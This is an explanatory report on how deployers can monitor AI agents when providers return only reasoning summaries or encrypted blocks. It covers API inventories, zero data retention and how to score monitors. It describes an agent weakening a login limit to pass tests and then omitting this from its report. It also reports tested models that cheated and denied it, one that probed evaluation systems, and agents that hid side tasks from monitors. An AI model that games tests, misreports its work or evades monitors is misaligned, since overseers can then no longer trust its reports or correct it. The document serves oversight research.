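# Monitoring AI agents when the model provider withholds reasoning and internal signals

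## What providers, deployers and security tools can each see

An AI agent is a program that connects a language model to tools. The model receives a task, requests an action such as opening a file or running a search, receives the result, and repeats this until it returns a final answer. Many companies that use agents rent the model from a provider, the company that trains and serves it, usually through an API (an interface that other software calls over a network). The company that puts the agent to work is the deployer, and it is responsible for what the agent does. An overseer is anyone whose job is to check the agent: the deployer's security team, a tool vendor, an outside evaluator or a regulator. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use "deployer" more broadly, for any company that operates an AI system and serves it to users, which includes most model providers.

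Overseers work from records, and the records of even a small task end up with several companies.

### One bug fix, from prompt to report

Suppose customers of an online shop keep getting logged out. A developer gives the ticket to a coding agent, which runs on the shop's own servers and calls a model that the shop buys through a cloud reseller. The agent finds and fixes a wrong date comparison in the login code. The tests still fail, because some of them enter wrong passwords on purpose and the login service locks the test account. The agent then opens a settings file that nobody asked it to touch, raises the number of failed logins allowed from 5 to 500, and reruns the tests, which pass. Its final report correctly says that the date comparison caused the problem and that all tests pass. But the live shop uses the same settings file, so after the next restart an attacker can try 500 passwords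 on an account instead of 5.

The first record is the prompt. The agent's control program, often called the scaffold, assembles it from the ticket, standing instructions, a list of tools and part of the code, then sends it to the model. The deployer can keep a full copy, and whoever runs the model receives one.

Next the model writes a reasoning trace, the text it produces for itself while working. If the trace mentions that the lockout was breaking the tests, it would explain the settings change better than anything else in the run. The trace is generated on the servers that run the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the deployer may get the trace itself, a summary or only a cryptographic signature, depending on the provider and settings, and that deployers now usually get a summary or nothing readable. Some providers return encrypted reasoning, a block that the deployer can store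 and send back but cannot read.

The model cannot write to a disk, so it next outputs a tool call, a structured request to put "500" in a certain line of a certain file. The scaffold carries out the request on the shop's machine. The provider and the shop both have the request, but only the shop has a record of the file changing. This difference matters more when the request is only to run a script and the script changes the file.

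The scaffold includes the result in its next request to the model, so the party running the model also receives the test output. That party can't independently check what the scaffold reports. The shop might have blocked the write or let the agent work on a throwaway copy.

Every party on the route has the agent's final report, but only those with access to the shop's code repository can check it against the files that changed. The consequences appear later, in the login service's logs. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that an agent's effects can remain in a file until an unrelated process acts on them, after the agent has exited.

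What a security vendor can add depends on where its software runs. Software inside the scaffold records prompts, responses and the tool calls that the scaffold declares, while software in the operating system records processes, file writes and network connections. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when an agent acts through a script. The scaffold's record shows that the script ran successfully, and the operating system's record shows a process writing to a file, but neither shows whether the write served the task. Bao and colleagues point out that whether a write to a system file is benign or malicious depends on the request behind it. Both papers connect the two kinds of record by capturing decrypted traffic between the agent and the model on the deployer's own machine, but this method can't recover reasoning that the provider never sent.

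Companies that run outside tools also keep their own records. If the agent pushes its change to a hosted code repository, the host logs the push. However, Chan and colleagues note that a tool provider knows only the part of an agent's activity that reaches its service. A regulator or outside evaluator starts with none of these records and has to ask for them.

### The signals, from the surface inwards

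The signals below run from the most visible to the deepest.

| Signal | What it is | What it might hold about the settings edit | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The text the model returns as its answer | Nothing: the report omits the edit | Everyone on the route |
| Tool calls | Structured requests for an action | The file and the new value, or only "run this script" | Whoever runs the model; the deployer; a vendor's tool in the scaffold |
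| Reasoning summary | A shorter text, written from the reasoning trace, that the provider returns in its place | Perhaps a phrase about adjusting the test setup | The provider; the deployer, if the API returns it |
| Reasoning trace | The text the model writes for itself while working | Perhaps the reason for choosing 500 | Whoever runs the model; the deployer only if the API returns it |
| Token probabilities | The likelihoods the model gives to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) | How close the model came to picking another file | Whoever runs the model; the deployer, if the API returns them |
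| Activations | The numbers computed inside the model as it runs | A pattern typical of weakening a security control | Whoever runs the model |

An action-only monitor uses tool calls, their results and final outputs. A reasoning monitor also reads the reasoning trace or a summary of it. Anyone quoting a result for a reasoning monitor should say which it read, because a summary can omit the most important line. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what an agent is doing.

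The last two rows need some arithmetic. Before each token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where zᵢ is the logit of token i. If only three file names were possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. APIs that return these values give their natural logarithms, called logprobs, so the first would appear as about −0.41. The probabilities show how likely the second choice was, which a trace that names only one file does not.

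At every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations, none of which has an obvious meaning on its own. A probe is a small classifier trained on these lists. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and raises a flag when the total passes a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the method to diagnostic work on what information a simple linear classifier can recover from a model's internal states, and describes how researchers have since turned probes into safety monitors.

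Whoever runs the model can read all six signals, although it may choose to store very little. The model must compute activations, then logits, then probabilities before it produces a token, and the trace and tool calls consist of tokens. The provider produces the summary itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a company reading such signals from its own models in training and testing: classifiers read internal activity at every sampled token, and automated investigators then examine tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The deployer receives what the provider decides to send. A main reason providers send little is that they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs or reasoning.

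If a shop buys its model through a cloud reseller, the model's developer may have no record of the run. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the documentation for Amazon's model-hosting service, Amazon keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for certain models and may review them, but the model's developer does not receive them. An overseer investigating the settings edit would have to ask the reseller first.

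### What the provider cannot see

The provider sees the settings edit as a request to change a number in a file. It can't tell from the request whether the file belongs to a live shop or a test copy, whether the developer had allowed changes to login settings, or whether a colleague will review the change before it goes live. The deployer knows these things or can find them out. Without that information, even a complete reasoning trace is not enough to tell whether anything went wrong.

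Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one agent session. It also could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered took place, or whether an agent that looked autonomous from the API had human reviewers downstream. Requests carry some context, such as standing instructions and the conversation so far, but the provider has to infer the deployer's arrangements from whatever text the deployer sends. In its own coding product, Anthropic can follow whole sessions because it supplies the scaffold as well as the model.

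The provider can see the model's reasoning and internal signals, while the deployer can see the context in which the agent is working. Neither can see both unless one company fills both roles or the two agree to share information.

### Hidden action and hidden information

Economists call this kind of problem an agency problem. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) describes an agent who chooses an action that affects the welfare of someone else, the principal, when the two have unequal information. With hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent did or infer it from the outcome, because chance also affects the outcome. Arrow's example is a patient who cannot check how diligent the physician was. With hidden information, the agent has made an observation that the principal lacks, so the principal may see the action and still not know whether it was the right one.

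Two such relations matter to the shop. In one, the shop is the principal and the provider is the agent. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the provider bills the customer in this relation. Providers charge by the token, and the word "Damascus" can consist of two tokens ("Dam", "ascus") or four ("Da", "ma", "s", "cus"). The customer sees the same word either way, so a dishonest provider could report four tokens when the model generated two, and charge double. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a related hidden action, in which the agent chooses which model to use and how many tokens to use, and the principal sees only the final output. The provider also has hidden information in this relation, because it knows what training and testing revealed about the model's weaknesses and the shop does not.

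In the other principal-agent relationship, the AI itself is the agent. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) treats an organisation as the principal of the model it adopts, facing hidden characteristics before adoption and hidden actions afterwards. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, identify three sources of the agent's private information: its context window (the text the model can take into account at once), parameters that nobody can readily interpret, and reasoning traces that the principal usually does not get. An explanation the agent gives afterwards is a separate piece of text and may not match the reasoning that preceded the action.

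If the shop reads only the agent's final reports, the settings edit is a hidden action. If it also logs file writes, it can see the edit but not the reason for it, which is a problem of hidden information. The agent may have been taking a shortcut to make the tests pass, misreading the ticket, or following an instruction that an attacker planted in the code. The shop can detect the edit with its own logs, but to learn the reason it depends largely on signals that the provider controls.

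The economic theory fits this case imperfectly. In Arrow's basic case, the principal sets a payment rule that rewards good outcomes. A shop cannot pay a model for good outcomes, and Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that realigning an AI agent's incentives would require knowing what, if anything, motivates it. They add that such agents cannot truly consent to the relationship, though the theory assumes that agents do. The shop doesn't set the provider's terms either, because providers set their prices alone, as Artola Velasco and colleagues note. Without the usual incentives, the shop has to rely more on monitoring.

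### True and false positive rates

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. The true positive rate is the share of bad runs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless runs it flags. Say the shop's agent completes 1,000 tasks and changes a file outside its remit in 20 of them. A monitor that flags 16 of those 20 has a true positive rate of 80%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 harmless runs, its false positive rate is 5%.

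The security team now has 65 alerts, of which only 16, about one in four, are real. If bad runs were ten times rarer, at 2 in 1,000, the same monitor with the same true and false positive rates would raise about 50 false alarms and catch one or two real cases. A security team therefore needs an estimate of how common the failure is to interpret a monitor's rates. Most monitors flag runs that score above a threshold, and lowering that threshold catches more bad runs but raises more false alarms. Flagging every run would give a true positive rate of 100%, but the alerts would be useless because they wouldn't separate bad runs from good ones.

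False alarms take time to review and can also interrupt work. OpenAI says that under the rules for its own training and testing, staff who receive a highest-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Both rates can be calculated only after someone has sorted the runs into bad and harmless. How to classify the settings edit depends on whether anyone at the shop had given the agent permission to change login limits, which the provider can't know. If a provider quotes rates for its own monitor, it has measured them using its own definition of a bad run, so the shop has to label a sample of its own runs to find out whether those rates hold for its agent.

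## Finding out what a model's API returns

Before the shop's security team can choose a monitor, it needs to know which signals it receives. These depend on the model, the settings of each request, the route by which the shop buys the model and sometimes the status of its account. The team therefore needs to make a dated inventory of the fields the API returns, using its own account, and repeat it whenever any of these factors changes.

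### Taking the inventory

The team starts with the provider's current documentation for the exact model and interface that the agent uses. One provider can run several interfaces that return different things. According to *Reasoning*, the guide to the Grok models from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), the Responses API returns encrypted reasoning, while the Chat Completions interface has no field for it. The team should save a dated copy of each page it reads, because providers rewrite these pages as new models come out.

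Next, the team sends test requests from the production account, by the production route, through the scaffold that the agent really uses. Five requests cover most of the variation:

1. A hard problem, with the agent's present settings.
2. The same problem with every reasoning option switched on.
3. A task that needs several tool calls, including a forced one if the scaffold ever forces the model to use a tool.
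4. A trivial question, on which the model may not reason at all.
5. The hard problem again with streaming switched the other way. (In a streamed response the text arrives piece by piece.)

Each request is worth sending several times because the same prompt can produce different responses. On current Claude models, the team can't remove this variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. The API rejects requests that change the temperature, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's main guide to Claude's reasoning output.

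The team then records the complete response before the scaffold or a software library processes it, because either can lose fields. Anthropic gives the example of code that keeps only blocks labelled "thinking" and silently drops "redacted thinking" blocks, which hold reasoning that Anthropic has encrypted for safety reasons.

The record should show whether each field contained text, was empty, was missing or returned an error. Empty and missing reasoning fields should not both be logged as "no reasoning", because they can mean different things. On Claude, an empty thinking block normally means that the model reasoned but the API withheld the text. A missing block may mean that the model skipped reasoning on that step or that the request turned reasoning off.

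Token counts need a note on whether the provider includes reasoning tokens in the output total. OpenAI does. A sample response in its *Reasoning models* guide, as of June 2026, has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. Google counts them separately, and a sample in its *Gemini thinking* guide has 171 output tokens plus 297 thought tokens. Comparing the two providers' output totals without adjusting for this difference will give the wrong answer.

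The team repeats the full inventory after any change of model, API version, reseller or scaffold. Between inventories, it can with little effort log the share of responses that contain a non-empty summary and raise an alert when that share drops.

### What the providers return

The table applies the procedure's first step to four commercial providers and DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and inspect). The commercial rows come mainly from the providers' guides. The DeepSeek row comes from *A False Average*, for which Shiromani and Richter (2026) sent test requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. "Test" marks an entry that a deployer has to fill in by sending its own requests.

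| Models and date of evidence | Full trace | Summary | Readable reasoning by default | Encrypted block | Reasoning token count | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reasoning models, Responses API, 22 Nov 2026 | No | On request; may require a verified organisation | None | By default when OpenAI does not store the response | Yes, inside the output total | Test |
| Anthropic's Claude, 25 Nov 2026 | No | On request for most recent models | None on Opus 4.7 and most later models; a summary on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Yes, in each thinking block | Yes, inside the output total | Test |
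| Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, Interactions API, June 2026 | No | On request; sometimes empty | None | Yes, in each thought step | Yes, separate from the output total | Test |
| SpaceXSI's Grok 4.7, Responses API, 23 Nov 2026 | No | Yes | A summary, in SpaceXSI's sample request | Yes, in every response | Yes | Test |
| DeepSeek through OpenRouter, 2026 (Shiromani and Richter) | Yes, with reasoning switched on | Unnecessary | Test | None reported | Test | Test; a deployer that runs the model can compute them |

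None of the four commercial providers has a setting that returns the full reasoning trace, but all four report how many tokens it used. Their reasoning guides are of little help with token probabilities, which matter for checking which model the provider is really serving. OpenAI's sample response has a field for log probabilities, but it contains an empty list, so the deployer has to request them from the model it uses and check what the API returns.

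The older of Google's two interfaces needs its own row in an inventory. It uses a different setting for requesting summaries, according to Google's *Gemini thinking* page for that interface as it stood in August 2026. The encrypted block is also less dependable there, because Gemini 2.5 models return one only when thinking is on and the request includes tool definitions.

What the API returns depends as much on which company serves the model as on which interface the customer calls. According to Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models*, a customer who uses Grok 4.1 through Google's cloud gets a reasoning token count but no field for reasoning content. The Grok row above would mislead that customer.

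DeepSeek's row depends on who runs the model. A host, like any provider, can return the trace or withhold it, but a deployer that runs the model itself sees the whole trace.

### How the full trace disappeared

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it hid the model's reasoning. Some competitors were more open at first. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, returned its thinking in full. A small Grok model from April 2025 apparently did too. The *xai grok 3 mini beta model card* from Box, which resells access to the model, lists the raw thinking traces as accessible.

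Anthropic changed what its API returns with Claude 4 in May 2025. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns its full thinking, while Claude 4 models return a summary and put the full thinking, encrypted, in a signature field. The full thinking was still available in readable form by arrangement. In October 2025, Anthropic told customers who needed it, "in rare cases", to contact the sales team, and AWS's *Extended thinking* (2026) sent AWS customers to their account team. A deployer that wants the full thinking today should ask whether the arrangement still exists and get the answer in writing.

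Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 return a summary of their reasoning by default, but Claude Opus 4.7 and most later models return an empty thinking field unless the request sets `display` to `summarized`. Anthropic says leaving out the summary lets responses start sooner. The customer still pays for every reasoning token.

Reasoning summaries have also become less detailed. On Opus 4.6 and earlier, the first few lines give more detailed reasoning than the rest. On Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, summarising starts with the first token, so those detailed lines no longer appear.

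Anthropic has also closed off the workaround of telling the agent to write out its reasoning in its answer. On Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and several later models, such a request might end in a refusal with the category `reasoning_extraction`. If a deployer put an instruction like this in its standing prompt to get better logs, some of the agent's tasks could now fail.

### How a provider makes the summary

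Suppose the shop's agent has just received failing results from the login tests. The model generates 3,000 tokens of reasoning on the provider's servers and then issues a call to open the settings file. At Anthropic, a different model from the one the shop requested summarizes that reasoning, and only the summary appears in the readable part of the response. The model that did the reasoning never receives the summary.

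The shop is therefore reading one model's summary of another model's reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the login limit, the reasoning may never have mentioned it, or the summariser may have left it out. Anthropic states that summaries preserve the key ideas, but a deployer has to test how often that holds for the ideas an overseer cares about.

The summariser can change while the main model's name stays the same. AWS warned Claude customers in January 2026 that the summariser's prompt might change. A monitor tuned to the wording of earlier summaries could then start missing cases or raising false alarms, even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. OpenAI has more than one summariser. Its computer-use model supports `concise` and its o4-mini model supports `detailed`. The `auto` setting selects the most detailed summariser available for the model. The inventory should record the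 summariser setting and the date.

### How an encrypted block keeps the conversation going

Each tool result reaches the model in a new request. If that request left out the model's earlier reasoning, it would include the model's call to read a settings file but not the reason for the call. To prevent this, the provider can store the reasoning on its own servers or return it to the deployer in encrypted form.

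In the second method, the provider encrypts the full trace and attaches it to the response, in a field that Anthropic and Google call a signature and OpenAI and SpaceXSI call encrypted content. The scaffold saves this block and, when the tool has finished, sends it back unchanged with the tool's result. The provider's server then decrypts the block and puts the original reasoning back into the model's prompt, and the model continues.

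The deployer can't use this channel to influence the reasoning. Anthropic ignores any text the deployer writes into the readable part of an omitted block, and its API uses the signature to verify that Claude generated the block. Google began enforcing the return of these signatures with Gemini 3 in November 2025, according to its *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*. *Beyond Training* reports that Gemini 3 Pro returns an error if a required signature is missing.

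Providers have tightened the conditions for reusing a reasoning block, in ways that developers of monitoring tools may not expect. OpenAI removes old reasoning from a request if the customer switches to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation. From GPT-6.2 on, it also removes the reasoning if someone has edited the part of the conversation that precedes it. OpenAI describes the removals as a safeguard against distillation. Anthropic's recent models have a similar check, and the API can reject the whole request if the check fails.

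If the shop's security software finds a password in an old tool result and blanks it out before the next request, it changes the conversation that came before the model's later reasoning. On GPT-6.2, the agent then loses that reasoning in the middle of its task. OpenAI reports each removal and the reason for it in a response field called `input_transformations`, which the deployer should log. On recent Claude models, the request may fail. It is safer to remove secrets before a tool result first goes to the model, and to add any warning at the end of the conversation.

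A block is also of little use to an outside evaluator. OpenAI drops reasoning that comes from another organisation. Blocks from four recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, work only in the account that produced them or a linked one.

### Why a correct inventory goes out of date

Changes in default settings are the easiest failure to overlook, because the agent keeps working. If a deployer moves its agent from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and changes only the model's name, the API returns empty fields instead of readable summaries, and the reasoning monitor keeps running with nothing to read. Some changes are easier to notice because the request fails. Older Claude models accept a request that sets thinking to `enabled` with a token budget, but *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's guide to that older mode, says that version 4.7 and later reject it with an error.

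Defaults can also change in the deployer's favour. In June 2026, OpenAI customers whose responses were not stored had to ask for encrypted reasoning in every request. By November, the API returned it by default. An inventory of the API's outputs made in June would therefore have been wrong by November, even though a scaffold written in June would still work.

Reasoning output is least dependable around tool calls, which make up most of an agent's work. Some Claude models let the deployer force a tool call, in which case the response starts with the call and has no thinking block. If the scaffold changes the thinking setting between a tool call and its result, the API disables thinking for that request without returning an error.

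Shiromani and Richter found gaps of this kind when they had three agents attempt 27 command-line tasks. In some runs, they told the agents to cheat and to describe their work innocently. Claude Opus produced 38 solutions in these runs that passed the tests without doing the work, and for 15 of them the API returned no thinking block on any turn. DeepSeek's API returned reasoning for all 21 of its such solutions, and GPT-5.4's returned a summary for 64 of 68. The paper does not explain Claude's gaps, but the model may have skipped the reasoning, which Anthropic's adaptive mode allows on easy steps. A monitor that relied on Claude's thinking would have had nothing to read in those 15 runs.

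Documentation can be wrong about tools as well. According to AWS's January 2026 page, the only tool choice setting allowed when Claude is thinking is `any`, which forces the model to use some tool. Anthropic allows only `auto` and `none` in the same thinking mode and treats `any` as an error. The AWS page also contradicts itself by stating elsewhere that thinking is incompatible with forced tool use. One test request would show whether a given account accepts `any`.

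Summaries can also disappear without notice. A user of Gemini 3 Pro Preview reported on Google's developer forum (*Missing Gemini thought summaries*) that summaries had suddenly stopped in ordinary calls but continued in streamed ones. A test that used only streamed calls would have missed the change. This is one person's report, and the cause may have been a temporary fault.

Developers can easily forget that what an API returns may depend on the account. OpenAI may require an organisation to complete verification before it can get summaries from the latest reasoning models. If the shop's developers test with a verified organisation and the agent runs under another, their inventory may list summaries that the agent can't get.

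Thinking blocks can contain progress updates as well as summaries of the model's reasoning. Several recent Claude models write these short notes between tool calls to tell the person watching the agent what they have found and what they will do next. With `display` set to `summarized`, nothing distinguishes the updates from the reasoning summaries. With the newer `updates` setting, which was still in beta in November 2026, the updates are the only text returned in thinking blocks. An overseer who mistook an update for private reasoning would give it too much weight, because the model wrote it for an audience.

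### Whether Claude returns its full reasoning

Anthropic's documentation states that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought," but two surveys from 2026 list Claude among the models that return it. *Beyond Training* describes three display modes for Claude and reports that one of them, "enabled", returns the raw chain of thought. Shiromani and Richter tested 55 models and classified 35 as returning it. Those 35 were the open-weight reasoning families and Claude.

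The error in *Beyond Training* comes from confusing two settings. `enabled` is a value of the setting that turns thinking on. A separate setting, `display`, determines what the deployer can read, and its values are `summarized`, `omitted` and, in beta, `updates`. Even in the older mode that uses `enabled`, Anthropic's sample code labels the result as a summary. The survey also wrongly describes Google's API as exposing only the signature, when both of Google's guides include working code for requesting summaries.

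Shiromani and Richter sent test requests but still mistook a summary of Claude's reasoning for the verbatim trace. A Claude response contains a block of fluent first-person reasoning with a signature attached. Sonnet 3.7 sent its full trace in the same format, and Anthropic noted in October 2025 that the format did not change when summaries replaced the full trace. OpenRouter then passes the text on in a field named `reasoning.text`. Shiromani and Richter could not have told from the format or the field name that the text was a summary.

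Token counts can often show whether an API returns a model's full reasoning or a summary. If a response reports 4,000 reasoning tokens and the visible reasoning comes to about 400, the visible text is a summary. The comparison works best on a hard problem that produces a long trace, because a summary of a short trace may be about as long as the trace itself. We can be more confident that DeepSeek returns the full trace, because its model's parameters are public and withholding the trace would not keep it secret.

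The mix-up affects one of the paper's results, a comparison of how well a monitor did with "raw" thinking from Claude and DeepSeek and how well it did with GPT-5.4's summaries. The comparison used cases where the agent's visible commentary had not looked very suspicious. Only five of these cases had "raw" thinking, and four of them came from Claude, so the comparison was mostly between Anthropic's summaries and OpenAI's.

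### What zero data retention does to the records

Under zero data retention, the provider agrees not to keep a customer's prompts and outputs after answering a request. Companies ask for it to protect source code or personal data, but it also leaves the provider with no copy to use as evidence of what an agent did.

Under OpenAI's ordinary arrangement, a deployer can let OpenAI store each response and can continue the conversation by sending only the previous response's identifier. The reasoning then stays on OpenAI's servers, and the deployer may hold little more than the visible output, the tool calls and the identifier.

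With zero data retention, OpenAI returns the reasoning as an encrypted block, which the scaffold has to keep for the model to continue that reasoning. The deployer can't read the block, and OpenAI, which could, doesn't keep a copy. If the scaffold deletes its blocks when the task ends, as a programmer might well have it do, no copy of the trace remains.

The same encrypted blocks come back when a single request sets `store` to false, but that setting only stops the provider from saving the response for use in later calls. The provider may still keep other logs, such as those used to detect abuse, so the deployer has to check the contract.

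An encrypted reasoning block is poor evidence of whether the provider has stored the reasoning. Grok 4.7 returns one with every response from the Responses API, and SpaceXSI explains that this default does not stop the company from storing the reasoning on its own servers. The company does not store it this way if the deployer explicitly requests the encrypted block, but the two responses can look the same to the deployer.

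Suppose the shop discovers the changed login limit six weeks after the agent made the edit. Under zero data retention, it can't ask the provider to look up the run. It has to rely on whatever its own systems saved of the full requests, the unprocessed responses, the encrypted blocks, and the model, account and settings used. The shop was free to save all of this because the agreement limits only the provider's storage. It will have summaries only if it requested them at the time of the run, since they come with the response.

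Before signing such an agreement, the shop should ask whether it covers reasoning traces as well as outputs, which interfaces it covers, and whether the provider makes exceptions for suspected abuse. If the shop buys through a reseller, it needs the same answers from the reseller. It should also ask whether the provider would decrypt a saved block during an investigation, because the blocks may be useless as evidence without that commitment.

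## Choosing signals for the failures that must be caught

The shop's security team has finished its inventory and knows which signals it receives. Whether those signals are enough depends on which failures the team has to catch. The *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, says that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. To choose signals, the team needs narrower categories than these, because failures of the same broad kind can leave very different evidence.

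An honest mistake is an error the agent doesn't know it is making, such as repairing the wrong date comparison. An agent exceeds its permissions when it does something nobody allowed, such as opening the login settings. It cheats on a test when it gets the test to pass without doing the work the test was meant to check. Concealed underperformance, or sandbagging, means deliberately working below its ability and letting the result pass for its best effort. A false report misdescribes what the agent did. In a leak, the agent sends customer data or passwords somewhere they shouldn't go.

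| Failure | Tool calls, results and outputs | Reasoning trace | Token probabilities | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Often: a test fails or a reviewer spots the error | Sometimes: the misreading may be there in writing, but the agent won't call it one | Sometimes: a near-tie suggests a guess, but a confident error leaves no mark | Possibly, if a probe can pick up uncertainty |
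| Exceeding permissions | Yes, if the deployer has listed what the agent may do | Gives the reason for the step | No: a forbidden step can be a very likely one | Possibly, for recognisable acts such as weakening a security control |
| Cheating on a test | Often, in the changed files; less so when the shortcut looks like a repair | Yes, when the agent plans the shortcut in writing | Little | Possibly |
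| Concealed underperformance | Hardly ever in a single run, because it looks like ordinary failure | The best chance, if the agent writes the decision down | Little | Possibly, even if the agent writes nothing |
| False report | Yes, when someone compares the report with the logs | Shows whether the agent knew the report was false | Little | Possibly |
| Leaking data | Yes, if the data or the destination is recognisable | Gives the purpose of an odd transfer | No | Possibly |

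A reasoning summary can show only the parts of the trace that the summariser kept. Many entries in the activations column are "possibly" because a probe detects only what someone trained it to detect. Token probabilities are a poor guide to most of these failures because they measure how likely the model was to write something, and a model can assign a high probability to a step that the deployer has forbidden.

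### Harmful on its face, or only in the light of its purpose

Failures are easiest to catch when the act looks harmful whatever the reason for it. In one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and at one point it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI reports that this set off a security alert, so nobody had to read the model's reasoning to see that something was wrong.

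Raising a login limit from 5 to 500 is different, because developers do it all the time on throwaway test servers. At the shop it was harmful because the live site used the same file, and it was cheating because the agent did it to make the tests pass. A monitor that receives only the changed number can't determine whether the change was harmful or whether it was cheating. An agent that conceals its underperformance may take no suspicious action and simply produce worse work than it could have.

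A deployer can make some failures easier to detect by writing rules. If the shop forbids its coding agent to change the login settings, a program that compares file writes with a list of forbidden files will catch any such edit, whatever the agent's motive. However, someone must then approve legitimate changes, and this approach works only for rules whose violations appear in a log. No log can establish that an agent broke the instruction "Do your best." An agent can also make a failure harder to detect by spreading a harmful job over several steps that each look routine.

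False reports are easier to catch by checking logs than by asking the agent. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks in the summer of 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. For the shop's team, the file history is much more reliable evidence of whether the agent raised the limit than the agent's own answer.

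Cheating itself is harder to count. AISI used a monitor to detect it and revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. AISI then ran it on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many the monitor missed. It still treats its totals as lower bounds.

### Scoring a monitor with one number

Experiments that compare monitors need a score that a monitor can't improve simply by flagging more runs. OpenAI uses one called g-mean squared, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, published the code for it along with most of the company's test datasets. The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, which is the share of harmless runs that the monitor correctly leaves alone. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, hence the name.)

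The shop's monitor from earlier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Its true negative rate is therefore 95%, and it scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor that flags runs at random with probability p catches a share p of the bad runs and leaves alone a share 1 − p of the harmless ones. Its score is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Any monitor that scores above 0.25 is therefore doing better than random flagging, but one that scores about 0.25 may also be doing better. For example, a monitor that catches 26% of bad runs and leaves alone 98% of harmless ones scores about 0.25, yet its alerts are far more informative than random ones.

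The score treats the two rates as equally important, but a security team usually shouldn't. If the rates were swapped, so that the monitor caught 95% of bad runs and left alone 80% of harmless ones, the score would still be 0.76. But in the shop's 1,000 tasks, 20 of them bad, this second monitor would raise 196 false alarms to find 19 real cases. About one alert in eleven would be real, compared with one in four for the first monitor. The gap between such monitors widens as failures get rarer, which may well be happening. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports findings that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A deployer reading a published g-mean squared should look for the two rates behind it.

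### What a monitor gains by reading the reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) presents a suite of tests for how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning trace. OpenAI found that reading the trace can be "far more effective" than watching actions and outputs alone. But OpenAI had access to the traces, and its customers get a summary at most, so they shouldn't expect the same gain.

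In some of these tests, researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint at the answer, and check whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the change made a difference. But a model's answers also vary from run to run, so an answer may change by chance and make the trace look as if it concealed something. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues added a filter to make the estimates less sensitive to cases where this random variation dominates.

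In January 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much seeing an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. METR gave each agent a main job, such as working out the structure of a molecule, and a side job, such as installing a software package with a known security hole. The agent was supposed to do both without alerting the monitor, another language model that knew only about the main job. The monitor read the record of the run and estimated the probability that the run deserved a flag. METR set the threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would be flagged.

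When GPT-5 was the agent and completed its side job, monitors caught 52% of runs on average without its reasoning and 80% with it. (METR's summary gives the gain as more than 50 percentage points, but its results show 28 points, or 54% more catches.) The reasoning made much less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, though monitors also caught Sonnet very often without them.

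The monitors were better at catching visible harm than hidden purpose. GPT-5, used as a monitor, caught nearly every run in which the side job was long or plainly suspicious. It tended to miss runs in which the agent could do most of the side job in its reasoning and only had to slip a short answer into a notes file. Monitors also often detected an odd step but then dismissed it. In one run, an agent downloaded and ran a tool that looks for weaknesses in a Linux system, and the monitor judged that this could be part of the main job.

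When the agent's reasoning was hidden, the monitor missed more side jobs as the agent became more capable relative to it. A deployer that upgrades its agent but keeps last year's cheap model as the monitor therefore makes its action-only monitoring worse, and the alert log will not show the decline.

METR's experiment was small, with six main jobs and nine side jobs, and at OpenAI's request only OpenAI's models read GPT-5's traces. The agents had no practice at hiding their side jobs and were mostly bad at it. If they hid them better, the gap between the two kinds of monitor might widen, because the agents' actions would reveal less. The gap might instead narrow if the agents also learned to keep their plans out of the trace.

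### Sandbox exits that an action-only monitor missed

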